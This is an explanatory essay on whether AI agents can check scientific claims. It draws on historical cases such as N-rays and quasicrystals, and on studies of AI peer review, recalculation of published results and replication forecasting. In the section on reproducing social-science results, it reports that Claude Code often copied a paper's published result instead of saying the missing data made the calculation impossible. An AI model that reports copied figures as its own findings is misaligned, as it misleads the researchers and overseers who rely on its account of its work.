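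A reading check would also have found a gap. Bednorz and Müller had not been able to test their material for the Meissner effect, a superconductor's expulsion of magnetic fields. According to Université Paris-Saclay, this is why they put the word "possible" in their title. Douglas Finnemore, a physicist at Iowa State University, told Time that his group read the paper, held a meeting and "decided there was nothing to it". A group at the University of Tokyo made the material and confirmed the discovery in November 1986. About three months later, Paul Chu of the University of Houston reported a related oxide that remained superconducting above 90 kelvin.

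Quasicrystals faced a stronger objection. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and his colleagues published an electron diffraction pattern from an alloy of aluminium and manganese that they had cooled very rapidly. The pattern had sharp spots, which crystallographers took as proof of a repeating structure. It also had fivefold symmetry, which a repeating structure cannot have. A turn through an angle θ can carry such a structure onto itself only if 2 cos θ is a whole number. Turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees meet this condition, but for a fifth of a turn

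2 cos 72° ≈ 0.618.

A checker with a textbook would therefore have reported that the finding contradicted a theorem, but the theorem applies only to structures that repeat. The crystallographer Alan Mackay had shown in 1982 that a pattern of tiles that never repeats can also produce sharp spots. A literature search in 1984 could have found the theorem, Mackay's result, or both, depending on how thorough it was.

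Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, proposed in 1985 that Shechtman's alloy consisted of ordinary cubic crystals joined at angles that imitated fivefold symmetry. The original grains were small and imperfect, so the published data could not completely rule out Pauling's explanation. In 1987 researchers in France and Japan grew quasicrystals large enough for X-ray diffraction, which convinced most crystallographers, though not Pauling. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

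Pauling's argument resembled Lummer's against N-rays. Both men named a familiar mechanism that could imitate the new effect, and both had some trouble making it fit. Lummer could not explain why some materials seemed to block the rays, and Pauling had to assume that his cubic crystals had an unusually large repeating unit. Pauling's case shows that even a specific, well-informed explanation of an error can be a false alarm. Someone who had only the two arguments probably could not have known that Lummer was right and Pauling was wrong.

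X-rays are a weaker example than people often suppose. Times Higher Education (1995) repeated a common story that Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the time, dismissed them as a hoax, but if he ever suspected one, he did not do so for long. Wilhelm Röntgen posted his paper to 90 physicists on New Year's Day 1896, and *A helping hand from the media*, on the Nobel Prize website, says that twelve of them, including Kelvin, also received nine photographs. Kelvin thanked him on 6 January and, after reading the paper, wrote on 17 January that he was "very much astonished and delighted".

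Röntgen's paper would have held up much better than Blondlot's notes if checked by reading alone. No theory predicted X-rays, but unlike N-rays, they marked a photographic plate directly, so other people could examine the evidence without training their eyes.

### What a warning is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate how much false alarms matter. Suppose 10 of 100 surprising claims are true, and a checker flags 90 per cent of the false claims and 20 per cent of the true ones.

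| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the 17 claims that pass, 9 are still false. The check has improved the odds that a claim is true from 10 to 90 to

(10/90) × (0.8/0.1) = 8/9,

which is a large improvement but still slightly worse than even. For nine tenths of the unflagged claims to be true, with the same rate of false alarms, the checker would have to catch 99 per cent of the false ones. It would do much better with less surprising claims. If half of the 100 were true, 40 true claims and only 5 false ones would pass.

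The value of flagging claims depends on what laboratories do with the flagged ones. Laboratories that tested only the 17 unflagged claims would skip 83 experiments and miss two of the ten discoveries. If they tested the flagged claims later instead, those two discoveries would only be delayed. Flagging would be more dangerous if every laboratory skipped the flagged claims. Finnemore's group dismissed the new superconductor, but this barely slowed the field because the Tokyo group tested it anyway.

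The rate of false alarms is harder to find out than the rate of detection. In some studies of AI reviewers, researchers plant errors in papers and count how many the systems catch, but don't measure false positives. In one such study, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. Combining the systems would also have combined their mistaken objections, which Litvak did not count.

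Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false positives, on unaltered copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. For most of the twelve systems the rate was below 10 per cent. This is a share of the objections raised, however, and the calculation above needs the share of sound papers that receive one. If a reviewer makes ten objections to every paper and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, then

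1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

so 40 per cent of sound papers will receive at least one mistaken objection. Most of those papers were also presumably less surprising than quasicrystals.

Surprise is a poor guide to whether a finding is false. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used five language models to measure how improbable the abstracts of more than two million papers were, all published just after the models were trained. The most improbable papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted. Celebrated papers are not always correct, but an agent that rejected whatever it rated improbable would discard a lot of important work.

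Human referees may not correct for this. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that people and language models both tend to score more disruptive papers lower. Zhang and Evans found that reviewers gave slightly higher scores on average to papers with higher perplexity, although the correlation was as low as 0.03 for some models. The two studies measured different things, since disruption depends on how later papers cite a work and perplexity depends on its wording.

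### Counting confirmations

An agent could also make the opposite mistake and accept a false or inflated claim because most papers supported it, as with N-rays, or because the pooled average did, as with precognition and ego depletion.

Confirmations add little if they can all share one flaw. Suppose there is a probability *a* that some common artefact would make every laboratory see an effect that does not exist. However many laboratories report it, their agreement can multiply the odds in its favour by at most

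1/*a*.

If *a* is one in ten, confirmations can raise a claim's odds by at most a factor of ten, however many there are. A claim that began at odds of 1 to 9 could then reach only 10 to 9, a little better than even.

Most people who claimed to see N-rays judged a faint glow by eye. The American Physical Society notes that most of them were also French, and that the discovery was a matter of national pride after a German had discovered X-rays. Polywater's supporters used more varied methods, including measurements of density, viscosity and spectra. But their samples all came from narrow glass or quartz tubes, so different instruments could give consistent results for the same contaminated liquid.

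The Tokyo group's work on superconductivity was more informative than another measurement of electrical resistance would have been. The researchers made their own samples and found the magnetic effect that Bednorz and Müller, at IBM, had not been able to test for. A fault in IBM's electrical measurements would not have produced that effect. An agent can often learn from published methods what confirmations have in common, which is more useful than knowing how many there are.

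Rapid growth in the number of papers doesn't separate true claims from false ones either. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) describes how an exciting finding can draw in many scientists, who publish intensely until it fails to hold up. Polywater and cold fusion are two of the best-known examples. But high-temperature superconductivity, which held up, caused a similar rush. *High-Temperature Superconductivity* (Rowell, 1991) recalls a "frenetic period of a year or so" after the Tokyo group announced its confirmation. Ackermann distinguishes successful findings by sustained publication, which nobody can observe during the first year.

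Language models can make the problem worse by treating a related paper as if it had answered the question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this with 40 questions from newly accepted papers. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98 per cent of them as unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. All six leading systems in the study had a similar gap and overstated what related papers had established.

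The models identified most of these overstatements when Zyskind had them check the full texts separately. Building the answer from those checks raised Astra's plain reporting from 8 to 95 per cent. An agent assessing N-rays would also need to read each paper separately, because an author who reported a new source of the rays had not necessarily tested whether they existed.

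## What AI agents find in published papers

Researchers can measure what an AI system finds in a single paper more easily than how well it judges a whole literature. They give the system a paper with a known error and check whether it reports the error. Some use papers whose authors later admitted a mistake, and others plant errors in papers that seem sound.

### Errors that authors admitted

The first results on errors that a paper's own authors had acknowledged were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 such errors in 83 papers. Each error had led to a correction or a retraction. SPOT leaves out errors that a reader could find only with outside data or code, so it tests almost entirely what can be found by reading the paper.

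The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors listed in SPOT, and 6.1 per cent of the problems it reported were on the list. Every unlisted problem counts as a false alarm, so the true share of valid reports could be higher, but specialists who examined some of the reports found misunderstandings typical of a student. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors.

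Later scores are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors from mathematics and computer science. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them in a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into parts and uses more computing time on the harder ones, found 26.

Some of this improvement comes from the choice of test. All 29 errors were in equations or proofs, the type o3 had already handled best, and the new grading program was more lenient than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. The corrections and retractions were also public, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them. Jayaram and colleagues did not count false alarms in this test. When they offered the tool to authors at two conferences, more than 90 per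 cent of respondents at each found it helpful, but only 56 per cent at one and 65 per cent at the other said its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

### Planted errors

Admitted errors are scarce, and only two of those in SPOT concern how an experiment was set up. Researchers can create as many test cases as they like by planting errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into machine-learning papers, each meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues planted 90 errors in five of their own papers to test a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from genomics to particle physics. The table also includes results from Litvak and from Zubeldia and colleagues, who included their own reviewing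 system, Skepthical.

| Test | Material | Best single system | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning, 713 errors | GPT-5, allowed ten guesses | 39% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Machine learning, 90 errors | Checker built on GPT-5 | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| Litvak | Psychology, 100 errors | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
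| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics, 177 errors | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning, 180 errors | GPT-5.5 with long instructions | 81% |

These percentages depend heavily on how hard the researchers made the errors to find. The systems found Litvak's first batch of errors so easily that Litvak replaced them with subtler ones. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones scientists make, so a score of 71 per cent does not mean that a system would find 71 per cent of the errors in a journal. The scores also predate the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series, which has replaced GPT-5.5.

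Results vary just as much with the model and its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to referee the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37.3 per cent but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

Different models also miss different errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 83 per cent of the errors, and combining models' results also helped in Litvak's test. Running the same model again helps less reliably. Four attempts doubled o3's score on SPOT, but three attempts by the same model found no additional errors in Litvak's test.

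Nguyen and colleagues' best system found 85 per cent of the planted errors in experimental design or analysis, such as reversing cause and effect, but only 47 per cent of the small changes to formulas and numbers. The low score may be partly due to poor test items. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged seven doubtful or not errors at all. Most of those seven were altered numbers or claims about results.

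Models can also catch a wrong fact without looking anything up. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a paper that gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training.

### How many of the objections are right

Bianchi and colleagues also ran their checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of them. They examined 316 of these reports, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes, a little over a quarter of the reports examined, serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. The sample came from papers in which the checker had already reported something serious, so this proportion may be lower in other papers.

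Scientists in other fields reached similar figures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 specialists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated 82 to 86 per cent of the criticisms from three AI systems as correct, compared with 92 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79 per cent for the worst. The correct AI criticisms tended to be more important than the human ones. The incorrect AI criticisms often came from ignorance of a subfield's conventions, losing track of a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerating minor problems.

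These systems could make only five criticisms of each paper. Litvak's best system made about 51 comments per paper, and 71 of its 512 comments matched a planted error. The rest may include comments on real flaws in the original papers as well as false alarms.

AI systems' mathematical objections need especially careful checking. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, 30 per cent of the leading systems' mathematical objections to unaltered astrophysics papers were false, as were 67 per cent of those to machine-learning papers. By comparison, 3 per cent of general objections, such as that the abstract contradicts the results, were false. A system that is good at finding planted mathematical errors can therefore still often object wrongly to equations in sound papers.

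### What the authors left out

Seven of Litvak's errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration information and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried other analyses and left them out, but none of the systems flagged this possibility.

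Models have trouble identifying missing text even when they can see the original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and a shortened copy and asked what had been removed. The models did poorly, though a simple program can solve this by comparing the two. Finding what a scientific paper omits is much harder, because a reviewer has only the published version.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well AI judges detect errors in notes of medical consultations. They gave the judges a transcript and a note, and measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below a correct version of the same note. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the note contained added or altered information, but only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing. Doctors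 in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to the models.

Fox and colleagues think the models do badly because an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the request did not solve this. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. The more sensitive of two versions of this method flagged 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6 per cent of the complete ones. That detection rate is still low, and a referee has no transcript of the experiment to make a list from. The nearest equivalent would be a list of what any good experiment of the same kind should report.

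Newer models may have a similar problem. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested two GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 on 21 papers after deleting the authors' statements of limitations and negative results. This lowered the papers' ratings by only about one percentile point more than deleting the same amount of background text did, and the difference could have been chance. The test was small and didn't measure whether the reviews mentioned the missing statements. But it suggests that authors can leave out limitations and negative results with little effect on these models' ratings.

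None of these results directly measures how often AI systems notice a missing control. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls out of their test because it is hard to establish objectively which controls a paper needs.

### Repeating the calculations

Agents find more of some kinds of errors when they can run code. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 detailed instructions, it found 79 per cent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and 55 per cent of the mathematical ones by reading alone. With the same instructions and the ability to run code, it found 91 and 71 per cent. Running code did not clearly help on the machine-learning papers, which contained less to calculate.

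But the agent did not always use its tools. When it received only the one-sentence request, it wrote no programs and found far fewer errors. Even with detailed instructions, it never opened any of the cited papers, although it could have. Skepthical, which was required to read the cited papers, found 47 per cent of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. No other system found more than 27 per cent.

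In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) tested recalculation on a larger scale, with 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, free software that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For each paper, a new agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had two to four hours to read the text, write a summary and a plan, run the calculations and compare its results with the published ones. The agents recalculated 571 published values and came within 5 per cent of about three quarters of them.

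The agents also raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers. By Huang's count, 85 of these first appeared after a calculation. In 22 cases the agent was working out why a calculation had failed, in 49 it was comparing a successful calculation with the paper, and in 14 it had run a second calculation as a check.

One of the 49 involved a 2016 paper by Reyes-Retana and Cervantes-Sodi on single layers of tungsten disulphide, WS<sub>2</sub>. In this material, the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion splits one of the electron energy levels in two. The paper gave the gap between them as 571 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and the agent got 429, a difference of

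(571 − 429) / 571 ≈ 25 per cent.

The difference alone did not show which figure was wrong. But the agent had also calculated the gap for molybdenum disulphide, a similar material, and came within 2 per cent of the paper's figure, so its general method seemed sound. It suspected the paper's tungsten pseudopotential, a simplified description of the atom's inner electrons. Huang later added the measured gap of 400 to 410 meV, which is much closer to the agent's result. Someone who looked up that measurement could have doubted the published figure without calculating anything, but would have had less idea where the error came from.

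AI agents raised genuine concerns about only two papers by reading alone. One paper gave the energy with which a phosgene molecule sticks to a carbon nanotube as 142 rydbergs, over a thousand times more than is plausible. The other omitted the atomic positions needed to repeat the calculation. A third concern came from a corrupted file.

### Why reading found so little

Huang's result does not show that reading is nearly useless, because the agents were told to reproduce each paper but were not asked to criticise it. Referees had also read all 111 papers already, so many of the errors that a reader could spot had probably been caught. The 88 concerns varied in seriousness. Huang classed 21 as errors in the paper, while others involved known biases, missing corrections or a calculation that the agent had done better.

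The count of 85 also depends on how Huang classified the concerns afterwards. Another language model, repeating the classification without seeing Huang's answers, classified 22 of the 85 as concerns that had already appeared in the agent's reading summary and that the calculation only quantified. By this count, 63 of the 88 concerns, or 72 per cent, needed a calculation to emerge.

In a separate trial, Huang did ask the agent to criticize a paper, a 2016 study by Pizzi and colleagues of very small transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony. The agent had to list its concerns about the physics before using any tools, and it listed 14. When it read about the available software first, it listed only five, mostly about things the software could easily calculate.

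One concern, which the agent found by reading the paper, was that Pizzi and colleagues had assumed no electrical resistance where the transistor meets its contacts. The agent then showed by calculation that this assumption mattered, because the smallest transistor, 5 nanometres long, would perform as claimed only if the resistance was below about 31 ohm-micrometres. The lowest anyone had achieved with a comparable material was 123. The journal's referees had not raised the point in their published reviews.

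In the same trial, the agent itself misinterpreted some of its results on how the arsenic layer vibrates. A human reviewer noticed the mistake by reading the agent's report.

### Reproducing social-science results

In the social sciences, an agent can often rerun an analysis because the researchers have published their data and code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 tasks from 54 papers. People had already confirmed that most of the results could be reproduced. Anthropic's Claude Code gave the correct answer in 93.4 per cent of tasks and OpenAI's Codex in 62.1 per cent. Codex often failed because software was missing or because the code used file locations that existed only on the original researchers' computers.

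Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the files, but Claude Code recognised only 63.3 per cent when it could also read the paper. It tended to copy the published result instead of reporting that it could not calculate one. A checker should therefore run the analysis before it sees the published result.

The task is harder without the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* reports that agents can still recover many results from the data and the paper's text, but that vague descriptions of methods limit them. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write its own analyses for 180 studies. It produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of these, but its effect size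 was within 0.05 of the published *d* in only 24 per cent.

A journal that treated every larger difference as a sign of error would therefore question three quarters of these papers. Many of the differences have other explanations. Analysts can make different but reasonable choices, and for some studies the researchers had only data from a later replication, which could show a different effect. In a subset of 82 studies, human analysts matched the published effect size in 28 per cent and the model in 40 per cent. The comparison favours the model, because it tested the paper's specific claim while the analysts could choose their own approach. Even an exact match would only reproduce a finding from existing data, and replicating it would require new data.

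### How the historical arguments compare

Some of the arguments against the historical claims resemble tasks that current systems do well, but others depend on their weakest abilities.

| Historical argument | Closest result from the tests |
|---|---|
| Fleischmann and Pons printed two wrong percentages and gave two distances for the same background measurement | The best systems found 91% of planted numerical errors, according to Zubeldia and colleagues |
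| Their cells produced far too few neutrons for the reported heat | An agent rejected an impossible energy for phosgene on reading the paper, as Huang reports |
| Their gamma-ray peak was too narrow, and several of the A-Lab's curves missed strong peaks | Huang found that agents made large errors when they read values from graphs, and o3 found none of the duplicated images in the test by Son and colleagues |
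| Polywater researchers had not tried reusing a capillary, and Blondlot did not report blinding the person who moved the photographic plate | No system found seven of the omissions planted by Litvak |

The case against Blondlot's wavelengths falls between these. The arithmetic is simple, and an agent that runs code would probably get it right. But Blondlot printed the slit width and the wavelengths without comparing them, so the agent would have to think of comparing them itself. Huang's trial suggests that an agent is more likely to do so if it must list its doubts about the physics before calculating.

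Lummer's argument about the eye required knowledge from another field. A current model was almost certainly trained on text about rods and cones, and Bianchi and colleagues' checker shows that a model can apply a remembered fact without a search. It is harder to say whether a model would connect the physiology of vision with a paper about radiation, because the errors planted in tests usually contradict something in the paper or in a work it cites.

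Instructions could make up for some of the omissions. For any experiment that relies on human judgement, an agent could be told to check whether the observer knew when the effect was supposed to appear, and this check would have applied to N-rays. A general checklist would not have included the question about reusing a polywater capillary, which was asked by people who had tried to make the liquid themselves.

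## Predicting a result before it is tested

A reader who finds no mistake in a paper can still estimate how likely its finding is to replicate. Researchers measure the accuracy of such estimates by collecting them from people or machines and comparing them with replication results the forecasters have not seen.

### The SCORE programme

The largest project of this kind is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which began in 2019 with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, then a DARPA programme manager, imagined something like a credit score for science. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. They released their main results in Nature and several preprints in April 2026.

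Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 of the papers. They counted a replication as successful if it was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 55 per cent of the claims replicated. The rate was 49 per cent when each paper counted once, so that a paper with two successes out of four added half a success. The first figure is higher because papers with several claims did better on average and had more weight in it.

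The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that is associated with variation in another, so for a typical effect this share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they had chosen only positive results, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. They also tried 13 definitions of success, which gave success rates from 29 to 75 per cent, so whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the definition used.

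A reader who wanted to reproduce the original analyses would usually have lacked the data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. The SCORE teams tested 143 papers and reproduced 54 per cent of them precisely and 74 per cent at least approximately. With the authors' data and code, those figures rose to 77 and 91 per cent. But the measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a successful reproduction did little to predict whether a finding would replicate.

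### Forecasts by people and by machines

Two SCORE teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets linked to the outcome of each replication, and the organisers treated the final price as a probability. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each claim and then gave estimates, and the organisers combined these mathematically. By the best measure for each project, Replication Markets forecasts were right 76 per cent of the time and repliCATS forecasts 78 per cent.

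These figures are uncertain because *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecasts against only 37 replications. The difference between 76 and 78 per cent is a single study, and a score of 28 out of 37 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60 to 87 per cent. Picking the best measure after seeing the results also overstates the forecasters' accuracy. The median across measures was 73 per cent for Replication Markets and 68 per cent for repliCATS. The New York Times gives a larger number of replications, 132, and a similar accuracy of about three quarters.

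It is unclear how much expertise helps. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate and were right 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was, they were right 67 per cent of the time. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), which used claims from COVID-19 preprints, beginners and more experienced forecasters did not differ significantly, and both groups showed some ability to beat chance.

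Three other SCORE teams built automated systems, none of which was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. The designers had few replication results, so they built the systems to predict the judgements of human experts. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that AI was picking up "some kind of signal" but was not accurate enough to use on its own.

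A later experiment by the Pennsylvania State University team shows how such a system can appear to work. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of simulated traders, trained on 402 earlier replications, that priced 30 claims from SCORE. Every final price was between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that all 30 would replicate. It was right about 17, the same score that always predicting replication would have earned. When human researchers traded alongside the simulated traders, the average error fell in four of the six fields, but the number of correct predictions dropped to 16.

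Another approach is to have a language model play the participants. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave four models the questions from up to 14 psychology experiments and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. When they did, the effect had usually replicated with people. But depending on the model and its settings, the simulations missed between 29 and 87 per cent of the effects that had replicated, so using them as a check would have raised many false alarms. The sample is tiny, and newer models may do better.

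### Scoring a forecast

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Center for Open Science, 2025) describes a public competition for automated forecasts that the center opened that year. Teams could use language models, agents or any other automated method. For each claim, they received details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value (the probability of data at least that extreme if there were no effect). They then gave a probability between 0 and 1 that the claim would replicate.

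The Center judged these numbers by the Brier score,

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²,

where *N* is the number of claims, *f* is the forecast for a claim, and *o* is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here is an invented example with four claims.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Replicated | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 0.7 | Replicated | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
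| 0.6 | Failed | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 0.3 | Failed | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The average is 0.58/4, or 0.145. A forecaster who answers 0.5 every time has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the score for no information. Picking a random number between 0 and 1 for each claim is worse, with an average score of about 0.33. The 30 prices from the simulated market give a Brier score of 0.249, almost the same as answering 0.5 every time.

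### Three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points (78% against 33%) | 32 points (61% against 29%) |

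In the first round, every team would have done better by submitting 0.5 for all 132 claims. The Center released the outcomes of that round before the second, so teams could train their systems on claims from the same programme. Every team's best model beat the baseline in the second round, but the median accuracy was only 63 per cent, up from 51, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the Center's preprint on the first two rounds.

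The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The Center for Open Science reports that the systems still separated better claims from worse ones but were too confident about the claims they rated highest. The teams may have expected the new claims to replicate at a rate similar to the earlier ones, when a smaller share did. Chance may also explain part of the drop, since the highest-rated fifth of the 41 claims is only about eight claims. The results for all three rounds use each team's best model, which the Center could identify only after it knew the outcomes, so they somewhat overstate the systems' accuracy.

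After the second round, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a workable way of evaluating research. That is still a modest standard. Suppose a forecaster sorts claims into two equal piles and correctly states the share *p* that will replicate in the better pile and 1 − *p* in the worse one. The Brier score is then

*p*(1 − *p*),

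which equals 0.20 when *p* is about 0.72. A system could meet the standard and still be wrong about more than one claim in four. The Center promised a fuller analysis of the competition for the autumn of 2026.

### What the p-value already reveals

A simple calculation does about as well as a market of experts. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, first estimated how large true effects tend to be in a field, using the test statistics its papers had printed. They then worked out how likely a finding with a given p-value is to be significant again, in the same direction, if somebody repeats the study with the same number of participants. In simplified form,

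*r*(*p*) = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − *z*)] *w*(*z* | *p*) d*z*,

where *z* is the true effect divided by its standard error, the bracket is the chance of a significant replication if the effect is that size, and *w* is how probable that size is, given the printed p-value *p*.

Vu and Faridani adjusted the calculation for the sizes of the actual replications and tested it on 70 studies that prediction markets had also covered. The calculation scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The difference is too small to matter, and the markets did better in one of the three fields. But the traders could use everything they knew about the topic and its researchers, so much of the useful information was evidently in the printed statistics. This also fits the improvement among laypeople who learned how strong the evidence was.

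By this calculation, a psychology finding that just reaches the 5 per cent threshold has about a 22 per cent chance of succeeding in a replication of the same size, and one with a p-value of 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance. Bem's first precognition experiment had 100 participants and an effect of 0.25, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014, so the formula gives it roughly a one-in-three chance. The formula ignores physics, so it would give an ordinary memory experiment with the same p-value the same forecast. A literature check would have put the chance for Bem's experiment much lower. The formula and the literature check are therefore worth combining, though neither identifies what went wrong in Bem's laboratory.

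### Forecasting experiments in other sciences

Most of these tests concern people's behaviour. In the natural sciences, researchers have more often asked models to predict an experiment's result from a description of its method. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 such questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered between 14 and 26 per cent of them correctly, and human experts answered about 20 per cent correctly. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer systems have since overtaken.

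The experts' one large advantage over the models was that they could tell which results were predictable. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on the questions they rated least predictable without an experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right around 20 per cent of the time, whatever rating they gave. An expert's confident objection to a claim would therefore have deserved attention, but a model's confidence was almost no guide to whether it was right. Background facts chosen by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but facts the models supplied themselves often lowered it.

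Language models did much better on an earlier test, in which they had to tell real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones. *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, from Neuroscience News, reports that they were right 81 per cent of the time and neuroscientists 63 per cent. That task was easier because the correct result was already on the page, whereas most of SciPredict's formats required the model to produce it.

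*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast within one set of questions, built from 4,760 scientific events. When GPT-5.4 chose which of several technical approaches had led to an advance, it was right 79 per cent of the time. When it predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 per cent of the time, while always answering no would have scored 57 per cent. In one case it doubted a real finding about opioid drugs in mice, then accepted an altered version that was false. Predicting whether a result will be published by a certain date is different from judging whether a published result is true, but the gap is still a reason not to trust a claim just because a model can suggest a plausible mechanism for it.

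The most encouraging evidence comes from economics and includes a current model. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their knowledge cutoffs, which reduces the risk that they remembered the answers. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect.

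Many effects in economics are small, so a forecast of no effect would often come close too. Vivalt therefore compared the models with two simple rules. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave a range for each effect, and these ranges were about as reliable as stated. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so the width gave some indication of which forecasts were likely to be wrong, unlike the models' confidence in SciPredict. Newer models explain only part of the difference between the two studies, since the older GPT-5.1 also beat both rules on the same papers, with an error of 0.030.

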